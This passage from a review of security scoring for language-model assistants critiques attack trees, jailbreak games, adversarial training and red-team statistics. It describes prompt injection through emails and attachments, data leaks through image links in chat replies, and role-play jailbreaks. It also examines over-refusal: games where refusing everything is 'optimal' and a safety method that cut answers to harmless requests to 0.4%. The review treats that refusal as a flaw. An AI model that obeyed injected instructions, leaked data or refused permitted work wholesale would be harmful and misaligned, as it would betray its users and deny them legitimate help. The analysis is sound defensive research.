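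One path to the first goal is prompt injection. The attacker can first gain access in any of five ways, such as infecting a user's computer or stealing a key that lets programs use the assistant. The attacker then either gives the model harmful instructions directly or plants them in something it will read, such as a translation or an entry in a knowledge base.

To score the leaves, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. Its exploitability part multiplies four ratings:

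```
exploitability = 8.22 x AV x AC x PR x UI

AV  where the attacker must be    network .85   adjacent .62   local .55   physical .20
AC  complexity of the attack      low .77       high .44
PR  privileges required           none .85      low .62        high .27
UI  help needed from a user       none .85      required .62
```

A simple attack over the network that needs no account and no help from a user scores 3.89, the highest possible value. For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a similar attack step in the public catalogue of known software flaws and copied its ratings. If several flaws matched, they used the one easiest to exploit. If none did, they adapted the ratings of a comparable flaw.

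An OR node takes the highest score among its parts, because the attacker can choose the easiest. An AND node takes the lowest, because the hardest part limits the attacker. A path likewise takes the lower score of its two stages. Harm is counted only at the root, where each goal adds 3.60 to the exploitability of the path. Rounding up the sum gives an overall score out of 10.

These are the five footholds for prompt injection, with the scores before and after a full set of defences:

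| Foothold | Score | Defence | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infect a user's computer | 3.89 | tie sessions to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | stronger login and short sessions | 0.71 |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 | narrower permissions | 1.23 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 | stricter encryption checks | 1.62 |
| Steal a key | 2.07 | limit what each key can do | 0.90 |

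Before any defences, the easiest foothold scores 3.89 and so does the injection itself. The path therefore scores 3.89, or 7.5 overall.

### Four packages of defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi give each defence a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, new infrastructure, day-to-day operation and inconvenience to users. Level 1 is a small configuration change that users don't notice. Level 2 might add a small service or an extra step for some users. Level 3 requires several teams and causes noticeable friction. Level 4 is an organisation-wide programme with continuing staff costs. The levels are not amounts of money.

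The paper then compares four packages:

| Package | Easiest foothold | Injection | Path | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
| Harden one major foothold | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Harden all footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on the injection only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Harden all footholds and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

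The last package adds a person who approves high-impact actions, at cost level 4, but the path score stays at 1.62 because the footholds already limit it. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because it can help a hospital avoid paying twice for the same protection, though they still recommend approval as a last resort. But the score stays the same because the method takes the minimum across the stages. If each stage had a probability of success and the stages were independent, a second barrier would lower the chance of a successful attack even if it was the weaker one.

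The ranking of the packages also depends on the branch. For attacks on the orchestrator, protecting the execution stage alone lowers the path's score to 1.62, the same as hardening every foothold.

The cost levels are hard to use for budgeting. Hardening one foothold is rated "3" and hardening all of them is rated "2–3", although the second package includes the first one's defence and five others. The range gives the levels of the individual defences, not their total. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find the greatest reduction per unit of cost, but that can't be calculated from these levels, because nobody has established that one level-3 project costs as much as three level-1 changes.

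A hospital that went by the scores alone could also remove defences from the packages. Keeping instructions and data in separate input channels has a cost level of 1 and is enough to rate the injection as high complexity, which gives a score of 2.22. The other guardrails in that package then don't change the score. Short sessions also make no difference to the path score once the hospital has hardened all the footholds in other ways. A rating with only two levels of complexity can't settle whether they would make a difference to real attackers.

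### Why most paths score 7.5

Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 have an overall score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose attacks that work over a network, which are usually simple and need neither an account nor a user's help. They also gave each goal one kind of serious harm and no other harm. CVSS allows only a few values for each rating, so many different attacks get the same total. The scoring also starts from a system without defences, facing scenarios chosen for their high impact.

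This explanation is convincing, but it means that the hospital cannot use the scores to decide which branch to deal with first, because all 13 have the maximum exploitability score of 3.89. The OR rule makes this more likely as a tree grows, since a single leaf with the maximum score gives the whole OR node that score. Nagaraja and Bahsi respond that the trees still show where each weakness lies, and that changes in the score matter more than its absolute value.

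A change in one branch's score can also mislead. Four of the five branches under the first goal score 3.89. If the hospital hardens every foothold for prompt injection, that branch falls to 1.62, but the goal stays at 3.89 under the paper's OR rule because an attacker could still go through the orchestrator.

The scores are not probabilities either, so a fall from 3.89 to 1.62 does not mean 58% fewer successful attacks. Any defence that changes the complexity rating from low to high multiplies a leaf's score by 0.57, whether it stops 5% of attacks or 95%. The scores also do not depend on which language model the hospital uses, although measured success rates in the public red-teaming contest differed 17-fold between models.

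Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four defence packages chosen in advance without searching for the best possible one, so they do not solve a game either. Taking the maximum at each OR node represents an attacker who responds to the defences in place. A small search over packages would therefore come close to a leader-follower solution, but another of their rules interferes with this.

### A rule that can reward the wrong defence

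That rule concerns how a foothold affects the next stage, the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that a fragile foothold, such as one that depends on rare timing, also makes the injection harder. They therefore rate the injection's complexity as low if most footholds have low complexity, and as high if most have high complexity or there is a tie.

In the paper's small example, an attacker has two footholds, both of low complexity. Hardening one produces a tie, so the injection counts as high complexity and its score falls from 2.84 to 1.62. But an attacker would use the other foothold, which is as easy to use as before. The paper calls the tie rule conservative, even though it makes the system look safer.

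The same thing can happen with the hospital's figures. Suppose it buys short sessions and software that detects intrusions on users' computers, both at cost level 2. Three of the five footholds now have high complexity:

| Foothold | Score | Complexity | Injection from there | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious authorised user | 2.84 | low | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Intercepted traffic | 2.22 | high | 2.22 | 2.22 |
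| Infected computer | 2.22 | high | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Stolen key | 2.07 | low | 3.89 | 2.07 |
| Hijacked account | 1.62 | high | 2.22 | 1.62 |

```
majority rule     min(2.84, 2.22)                      = 2.22
route by route    max(2.84, 2.22, 2.22, 2.07, 1.62)    = 2.84
```

The majority rule makes the two purchases appear to protect the path as well as the guardrails do, although neither hinders an authorised user with bad intentions, whose route still scores 2.84. Scoring each route separately and taking the highest score avoids this error. Doing so leaves the paper's published scores for prompt injection unchanged, so the error matters more for a hospital that might reuse the method than for the paper's results.

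Under the majority rule, finding another attack can also lower the score. If a tree has one easy foothold and an analyst adds a difficult one, the tie makes the injection look harder, even though the attacker now has an extra option. In the yes-or-no game, an extra attack can never help the defender.

### An agent with several ways to leak data

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler rules to score attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. In its scenario, a developer who runs a booking website lets the agent answer customers' emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer sends an attachment with hidden instructions to steal other customers' data. The attack succeeds only if it manipulates the agent and gets the data out.

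The analysts rate the likelihood of each attack step as low, moderate or high. They take the highest rating among alternatives and the lowest across the two requirements, then combine the result with the harm to get a risk score from 1 to 9. Without extra defences, the risk is 9. The developer can run the agent's commands in a container with no network access, which blocks one route for the data to leave. But the agent can still send email through a tool outside the container. It can also put the data in the web address of an image in its chat reply, and the chat app sends the data out when it loads the image, so the risk stays at 9. To lower it to 3, the developer also has to restrict who can receive email and clean up links in the agent's replies.

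The tree for the company's email assistant does not cover the image trick. In that tree, human approval before sending (H) blocks the mail route. But if the assistant also answers staff in a chat window that loads images automatically, an attacker could extract a document without any message for a person to approve. The company would need another defence to block that route.

Van hamme and colleagues warn that their rules may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely paths interact. They also include accidents, such as one in which the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels paid ones too. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers this risk from 6 to 3. This reduction would not count in a game between an attacker and a defender, because the accident needs no attacker.

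### Attacks that nobody has listed

A tree can score only the attacks that someone has put in it. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are limited by the analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogues they consulted. Studies of other methods suggest that this limit is serious. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reviews research on STRIDE, a widely used checklist of six types of threat. In that research, most of the threats that STRIDE users identified were real, but they missed many others.

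Published lists of attacks can give an analyst possible leaves for a tree. For example, *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) rates fifty attacks on language models used in education. A flat list like this doesn't show which attacks depend on each other or which defence would block several at once.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, checked how much of the known territory the standard tests cover. From 932 papers and their own reasoning about threats, they compiled 507 types of attack and ways of generating attacks. They sorted these into 24 cells by the attacker's target and the kind of defence the attack gets past. They then mapped three major benchmarks onto the cells:

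| Attacker's target | Types of attack listed | Cells with a benchmark (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Get past safety training | 377 | 4 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 68 | 1 |
| Extract information | 35 | 1 |
| Disrupt the service | 27 | 0 |

The benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, and adding three more benchmarks covered no new ones. None of the six benchmarks tests for disruption, the hospital attacker's third goal, which has seven branches in the tree. One disruption attack in the literature made a model produce 46 times as much text. A tree built only from benchmark results would omit this goal, and an analyst who added it would find no standard success rates for its leaves.

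The 25% figure counts every cell equally. Coverage is about 80% when cells are weighted by the number of attack types they contain, because the benchmarks concentrate on the most-studied attacks. The audit took its papers from a single database, which contained only 8 of the 26 relevant papers cited in an independent survey, although the techniques in the other 18 did appear in the list. Iyer and colleagues also leave out attacks during training, such as data poisoning, which the hospital tree includes.

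*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts the research into a grid of 28 cells and finds no defences in seven of them. Three of those seven contain documented attacks, which an accurate tree would show without a countermeasure.

A tree's completeness is easier to check against a model of the system. If the model describes every component and what an attacker can do from each one, a program can generate the attacks that follow and compare them with the tree. *ATAG* (2025) describes a generator that produces attack graphs for applications made of several AI agents, using logical rules and a database of weaknesses in language models. A tree that contained every attack in such a graph would be complete relative to those rules, but both would lack any attack that the rules omit.

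### Trees that language models draft

Software can also suggest branches that an analyst might overlook. *SynAT* (2026) describes a system that builds attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts at Huawei accepted 102 of its 121 trees. They rejected 13 because the company's database already contained those attacks, and six because the trees were hard to understand.

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *ThreatForest*, instead start from a program's source code. Their system uses several AI agents to propose threats, draw an attack tree for each, match each step to a catalogue of known techniques and suggest defences. They tried it on seven applications, including a chatbot, using a model from 2025, and compared it with asking the same model for everything at once:

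| Average per application | Several agents | One request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Quality of the trees (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Defensible matches to known techniques | 29% | 63% |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The agents produced almost three times as many steps, but they did not necessarily miss fewer attacks, and Leo and colleagues had no complete list of attacks to compare the trees with. A panel of language models gave the quality scores, and it may overlook the same problems as the model that drew the trees. Expert review is therefore still necessary. The system also draws each tree separately, so a step that serves two threats appears twice.

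The system calculates each step's probability of success from such things as its depth in the tree and how closely its wording matches a catalogue entry. The calculation uses no test attacks, and the panel judged only 29% of the catalogue matches defensible, so the trees are less quantitative than they look. The system also lists its defences separately from the trees, so an analyst would have to add the attacker's responses to those defences before treating the result as a game.

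### Who can read and check a tree

Schneier's advice to have other people add to a tree works only if those people can read it. In a hospital, they might include doctors and managers, who know how staff really use the assistant.

Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues showed 25 people a training video and then tested them on attack-defence trees (*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, 2024). Participants answered questions about the notation and example trees, and extended trees themselves. They understood the trees well, as did 49 people who took the test in person for a follow-up (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, 2025). But the participants in both experiments had technical backgrounds.

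Schiele and Gadyatskaya compared 53 students who had a strong computer science background with 49 who had very little. They found no significant difference in how well the two groups used attack-defence trees or in what they thought of them. The trees the students drew for their own scenarios were also similar in size and quality. An earlier study found that people with a computer science background did better, but it tested attack graphs and fault trees rather than attack-defence trees.

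These results support showing a tree to people outside the security team. They don't show that those people would find the missing attacks, because the students chose their own scenarios and there was no list of attacks to find. The trees in Schiele and Gadyatskaya's study also had no costs, probabilities or scores. A hospital manager might follow every branch of the prompt-injection tree and still misread a drop from 3.89 to 1.62 as meaning that more than half of the attacks would now fail.

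## Game trees built by software from conversations and intrusion tests

The trees for the hospital assistant and the booking agent treat manipulating a language model as a single step. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) represents that step as a game of its own. It covers jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to give an answer that its safety rules forbid. The user and the model take turns, so each conversation is a path through the tree of an extensive-form game. Software can build part of the tree by sending prompts to a real model and recording the replies.

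### A conversation as a game

The attacker opens with a prompt. The model, as the defender, can answer, refuse or steer the conversation towards something safer, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, while a safe exchange or a blocked request scores 0 for both, so the game is zero-sum.

In the leader-follower solution, the defender chooses each reply knowing that the attacker will see it and send the best possible follow-up. Backward induction gives the value of each reply. This is a simplified version of Han and Zhu's example, with the attacker's payoffs:

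```
Attacker: harmless question ................. 0
Attacker: harmful request as role-play
   Model: answer ............................ 1
   Model: refuse ............................ 0
   Model: redirect
      Attacker: follow-up in the same role
         Model: answer ...................... 1
         Model: refuse ...................... 0
```

Backward induction gives redirecting a value of 0 in this example, the same as refusing at once, because the model can still refuse the follow-up. Han and Zhu use the example to argue that redirecting can be short-sighted, because it gives the attacker another attempt. That attempt is dangerous only if the model might answer the follow-up by mistake, and this game has no chance moves to represent mistakes.

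### Refusing everything is an optimal defence

The defender's payoff is never higher than 0, and a refusal always earns 0. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, therefore plays the game perfectly. The game's value is 0 for any model that can refuse, so it can't be used to rank models or defences.

Allowing for mistakes makes refusal score even better. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests that look alike. Ten come from attackers, and answering those would produce a jailbreak in half of the cases. The defender's loss is 5 if the model answers everything and 0 if it refuses everything. If each wrongly refused request counted for even a hundredth of a jailbreak, refusing everything would give a loss of 9.9, and answering everything would be the better choice.

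Real training can end up close to this solution. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of LLM-LAT, an existing safety method, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The method almost eliminated harmful answers, and the result would count as a nearly perfect defence under Han and Zhu's payoffs. But on a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the share that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

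### Building a partial tree by sampling

No program can list every possible conversation. Han and Zhu therefore adapt a method from robotics, the rapidly exploring random tree, in which a robot plans a route by repeatedly picking a random point and extending the nearest branch a short way towards it. In their version, the points are prompts and the distance between them reflects how much they differ in meaning. Each round has four steps:

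1. Generate a candidate prompt.
2. Find the most similar prompt already in the tree.
3. Write a new prompt that lies between the two and send it to the model.
4. Extend the branch if the model answers safely or redirects, and end it if the model refuses or the jailbreak works.

The program then adds the model's replies and the refused prompts to produce a partial game tree. Any attack the search missed makes the defender look safer than it is, as in a tree drawn by hand.

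Their defence, the Purple Agent, runs a similar search. It stores every prompt that has caused a jailbreak. After a safe reply, it also tries possible follow-ups and stores the ones that would have worked. It then blocks any new prompt that closely resembles a stored one.

Han and Zhu tested the defence on four models, with five runs per setting. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks per run for the stronger of their two search methods, which concentrates on promising lines of attack:

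| Model | Prompts per run | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 33.8 | 27.2 |

The number of jailbreaks fell for every model, although Llama's drop was no larger than the typical variation between runs. But an attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, and even in the defence's best setting the attacker averaged more than four per run.

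The counts may also overstate the improvement. Blocking prompts that resemble earlier successes removes near-copies, so the total can fall even if every distinct weakness remains open. When the defence blocks a prompt, the simulated attacker moves on to another sample, whereas an adaptive attacker would learn how different a prompt has to be to get through.

At 200 prompts, the defence blocked only about 19 per run. Han and Zhu take such low numbers as a sign that the defence barely affects ordinary use. But every prompt in the experiment came from a search for jailbreaks, so the results don't show how many legitimate requests it would refuse.

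### An average where the attacker needs a maximum

Since nobody can solve the whole game, Han and Zhu define a local equilibrium around the current conversation. They score each attempt as 1 if it produces a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and sample variations that the attacker might try next. A conversation without a jailbreak is in local equilibrium if:

```
average score of the sampled variations  <=  0 + ε
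```

Here ε is a tolerance, and a small ε means few of the variations work. Testing the variations is more informative than testing a single prompt because it distinguishes a model that resists a whole family of attacks from one that happened to refuse one wording.

This is still a weak test of security because it averages over variations. An equilibrium normally requires that the attacker's best deviation gains almost nothing, and here the best deviation is any variation that works. If one variation in a hundred works, the average gain is 0.01, which passes the test with a tolerance of 0.05, but an attacker who tries 200 random variations has an 87% chance of finding one that works. Claude Opus 4.5 showed this pattern in the public red-teaming contest, where attacks on it rarely worked but participants broke about a third of the tasks. If the test used the maximum instead of the average,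 a conversation would pass only if no variation worked.

Han and Zhu present two-dimensional maps of the successful prompts as evidence that the Purple Agent reaches a local equilibrium. The prompts form dense clusters without the defence but are scattered when it is used. A rule that blocks close neighbours of earlier successes would produce this scatter even if the remaining jailbreaks were easy to find.

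### Attack graphs drawn from intrusion tests

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) builds games from the logs of an AI agent trying to break into a computer system. A language model reads the log and draws an attack graph, marking the vulnerable points. A program solves a game on the graph, and a short summary of the solution goes into the agent's instructions. The cycle repeats about every 80 tool calls.

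The game is an existing one called Cut-the-Rope. An intruder starts at a point unknown to the defender on a path to the target. Between inspections, the intruder advances by a random number of steps, two on average. The defender inspects one node at a time and wins by finding the intruder there. Like the analyst who could watch only one route, the defender does best to choose at random, and the program finds the probabilities that minimise the intruder's best chance of success. In one example, the defender should inspect one node 67% of the time and a second node 33% of the time, which limits the intruder's chance of success to 3.5%.

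Cut-the-Rope normally needs experts to estimate how likely each step is to succeed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replace these probabilities with effort scores, based on how many messages and how much text and money the agent needed to get from one point to the next weakness. The resulting value therefore depends partly on how one agent happened to work and does not measure the probability of a break-in.

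The value is sometimes misleading. If the starting point connects directly to a weakness, the defender has nothing in between to inspect, and the program returns 0. Anyone who read that as the attacker's chance of success would rate an exposed system as perfectly safe.

In five real exercises, graphs generated by language models included 70–90% of the key nodes that human experts had identified. Each graph cost at most $0.64, compared with at least $22.50 for an expert's. However, a model generates a different graph each time it processes the same log, so the game's solution can change too.

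To test the guidance, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an agent 44 times against a practice server with a well-known flaw, with a limit of 40 minutes per run:

| Guidance | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | $2.71 |
| Digest written by fixed rules | 3 of 15 | $0.32 |
| Digest written by a language model | 6 of 14 | $0.12 |

The success rate rose from 13% with no guidance to 43% with the model's digest, but the samples are small. If the digest made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in nine experiments. Most of the saving came from cheaper runs, which cost about 5 cents each instead of 36, and the rest came from the higher success rate.

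It's also unclear how much the game contributed. Both digests used equilibrium calculations, but the one written by fixed rules produced only one more success than no guidance. The digest written by a language model may have helped mainly by summarising the agent's progress. The experiment did not test this with a group that received a model-written summary without the equilibrium.

The researchers also had guided teams play an unguided team in two easy attack-and-defence challenges, with up to 25 matches per pairing. Each team had an attacking and a defending agent, and the remaining matches were ties:

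| Agents with guidance | First challenge: won / lost | Second challenge: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33% / 43% | 19% / 24% |
| Defender only | 57% / 29% | 25% / 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 53% / 24% | 14% / 32% |
| Both, with a shared graph | 38% / 33% | 52% / 29% |

Teams that guided only the attacker lost more often than they won. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that guided attackers kept trying paths that no longer worked. Guiding only the defender helped in both challenges. These experiments test whether the digest makes an agent more effective. They don't test whether the game's value predicts how often attacks succeed, and a company would need evidence that it does before using the value as a security score.

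### Models trained against each other

Liu and colleagues use a game to train a language model instead of analysing it. The model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defences, and the defender responds. A separate judge model scores the exchange, and whatever one side gains the other loses.

Their theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt. If one prompt still produced an unsafe response, an attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender to −1, the worst possible score. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which would score at least 0, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

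The proof therefore relies on the same always-refusing defender that solves Han and Zhu's game. To avoid training such a model, Liu and colleagues include harmless requests, penalise the defender for refusing them and reward the attacker for causing those refusals. This keeps the main contest zero-sum, but few real attackers would gain from making a model refuse other people's harmless requests.

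Language models also vary their answers, so a model could have a good average score and still occasionally give a dangerous response. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, even those the attacker would never choose. If a response had a negative score, the defender could improve by replacing it with a refusal, so at this stronger equilibrium no response is unsafe. The scoring rule defines "unsafe", so neither theorem protects against a judge that misses harmful answers.

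Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium it describes. Wen and colleagues say that computing the equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and the defender in turn. In Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, training reduced the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that refines its prompts, from 30.5% to 18.5%. An attack spread over several turns still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

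Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DACE* that this kind of training often converges too early, with the attacker coming to rely on a few kinds of attack and the defender losing its resistance to older ones. When they tested the attacker from *MAGIC* on four models it had not trained against, its average success rate was 14%, down from 33% before training. A defender that does well against such an attacker may therefore have learned very little.

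Their own method rewards the attacker for covering more kinds of attack and makes the defender practise against old ones. The resulting attacker was much stronger, with an average success rate of 68% on the same four models. Its own defender still held it to about 5%. But on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, other attackers did far better than the training partner against the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way:

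| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Training partner from the same round | 1.6–3.4% |
| Five other automated attackers | 10.3–42.8% |
| Multi-turn attacker, ten strategies per task | 79.1% |

In a zero-sum equilibrium, no attacker allowed by the game can do better against the defender than the equilibrium attacker. The gap between the first two rows therefore suggests that training did not reach an equilibrium. The game allows only one prompt, so the multi-turn attacker falls outside it. That attacker also gets ten chances at each task. A company that used the training partner's success rate as a security score would greatly underestimate its risk.

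In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject the zero-sum assumption. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which harms nobody. They instead reward the attacker for getting useful answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, and train separate models for the two roles. On Qwen2.5-7B, the PAIR attack succeeded 7.2% of the time against their defender and 37.2% against Liu and colleagues' defender.

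The new payoffs do not explain all of that improvement. On HarmBench, prepared attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against the defender from Liu and colleagues and 4.7% against the new one. A version with the new payoffs and separate models, but a training method closer to the older one, lowered the rate only to 14.9%. When the new method was used without training the attacker to find jailbreaks, the rate was 5.1%, so training the attacker added little on this benchmark. It helped more on another benchmark, where attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time against a defender that had practised without a trained attacker and 8.5% against one that had practised with one.

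This kind of training can harden a model and produce an attacker for later tests, but it doesn't score the system around the model. With ten attempts per task, the attacker that Paulus and colleagues trained succeeded on 55.6% of tasks against the original Qwen model and 11.3% against their defender. An analyst could use a rate like this for one leaf of an attack-defence tree if the leaf allowed the same number of attempts. These attackers only try to get harmful answers to their own requests, so they would have to learn to hijack an agent through its mail before their success rate could be used for step B of the email example, in which the assistant obeys a hostile mail.

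## Estimating success probabilities from red-team tests

A red-team result can estimate a leaf's success probability only if the test and the leaf describe the same event. For example, B is the step in which the email assistant obeys a hostile email. A probability of 0.03 for B is meaningless until the analyst specifies what the email asks for, who wrote it, how many emails the attacker may send and who decides whether the assistant obeyed. Changing these details can move the correct probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

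### What the number on a leaf refers to

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack's success rate as an estimate, just as doctors use the survival rate in a drug trial to estimate survival among future patients. Doctors wouldn't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, because these are different quantities. For an attack, the threat model defines the probability being estimated. The threat model specifies what counts as success, the distribution of attacker goals, and conditions such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. The tester also has to choose how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.

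Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared if the probabilities behind them are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability well. Published comparisons often do not meet the first condition. In one, two methods of jailbreaking a Llama 2 model scored 0.89 and 0.31. The researchers had drawn 392 responses to each request for the higher-scoring method and scored the most promising one, but had drawn only one response for the other method. A request that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the number of tries could account for much of the gap.

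Simply repeating a harmful request is a strong attack. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods reported that unaltered harmful requests, made once, succeeded 31% of the time against a small Llama 2 model, while the best method succeeded 88% of the time with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues made each unaltered request 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and reached 83%. The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the 5-point difference means little. An analyst who put 0.88 on a leaf labelled "expert attacker" might overlook an unskilled attacker who does almost as well by repeating the request.

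The goals need checking too. That evaluation included ten requests meant to violate a ban on political activities, and jailbreaks for these requests succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Working out which attack a published rate refers to can also take some work, since Iyer and colleagues found one well-known attack under 29 different names.

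A usable label for B might look like this:

```
event      the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a mail
goal       send out one named document
attacker   a stranger who knows which model the assistant uses
attempts   up to 10 mails
success    a program finds the document among the sent messages
value      the chance that at least one of the 10 mails works
```

### When the judge is wrong

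The success check in this label is fairly safe, because a document has either left the company or not. Jailbreak tests usually rely on a language model to decide whether an answer was harmful, and its mistakes change the rate. Call the share of real successes that the judge recognises the hit rate, and the share of failures that it counts as successes the false-alarm rate. Then, on average:

```
measured rate  =  hit rate x true rate
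                  + false-alarm rate x (1 - true rate)
```

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge makes more false alarms than missed successes on the first system and the reverse on the second. This can happen in practice. An earlier study found that automatic judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm, which was rare with other models.

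False alarms matter most for well-defended systems. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works, and the judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The measured success rate will be about 1.1%, or 11 times the true rate. More attempts at a task also make at least one false alarm more likely. If false alarms are independent, the judge has an 87% chance of marking at least one of 200 failed attempts as a success.

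An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

```
true rate  =  (measured rate - false-alarm rate)
              / (hit rate - false-alarm rate)
```

With a measured success rate of 5%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, the true success rate is about 1.2%. If the false-alarm rate is 5% instead, the true success rate is 0. When successes are rare, having people check every reported success is therefore better than relying on the formula.

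### No successes, and tasks that differ

Suppose a red team attacks an assistant 300 times and never succeeds. If the attacks are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only success rates above about 1%. After n attacks with no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

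An analyst who enters 0 for such a leaf removes every exploit path that runs through it. The test supports a range from 0 to 0.01, so a company that receives 500 hostile emails a year could still expect up to five successful attacks.

The upper limit on the success probability is higher when attempts resemble one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a test of browser agents with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded with auto mode on, which adds one safeguard on what the agent reads and another on what it does. If all 1,100 attempts are independent, the upper limit is 0.27%. If the ten attempts at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 110 independent attempts, and the limit is closer to 2.7%.

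The results of the tests without safeguards suggest using the higher limit. In those tests, 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have been spread over about 26 of them.

Such differences between tasks have a large effect once the attacker can try again. Take a mean success rate of 0.3 per try and a budget of ten tries:

```
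every task succeeds at 0.3        1 - 0.7^10            =  0.97
half at 0.6, half never           0.5 x (1 - 0.4^10)    =  0.50
```

If a red team publishes only the mean, the analyst can't tell these cases apart. In the second case, 0.50 is also a poor value for the leaf because it describes no actual target. A company should use almost 1 if its assistant resembles the vulnerable tasks and 0 if it resembles the others, so it would be better to find out what separates the two groups.

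Chouldechova and colleagues produced this effect by varying how random a Llama 2 model's answers were and making each harmful request 49 times. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness gave many requests a small chance of working where they had almost none before, and 49 tries were enough for one to succeed.

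### How success grows with the attempt budget

Since the mean per try is not enough, the most useful test results give success at several attempt budgets. Anthropic published such figures for Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injection attacks. They show the chance that at least one attack works:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
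| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These rates are close to what they would be if attempts were independent. For Fable 5.1, five of 7,124 runs (0.07%) were successful attacks, and multiplying that rate by 10 and 15 gives the published figures for 10 and 15 attempts.

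However, Gray Swan took the attacks from its public competitions and kept 1,804 that had worked on several models. Models that were targets in those competitions do worse on the benchmark because many of the attacks were written for them, so Anthropic leaves those models out. The 1.0% is therefore the chance that one of 15 existing attacks works on a new model. It would suit a leaf where the attacker copies published attacks, but not one where the attacker writes new ones.

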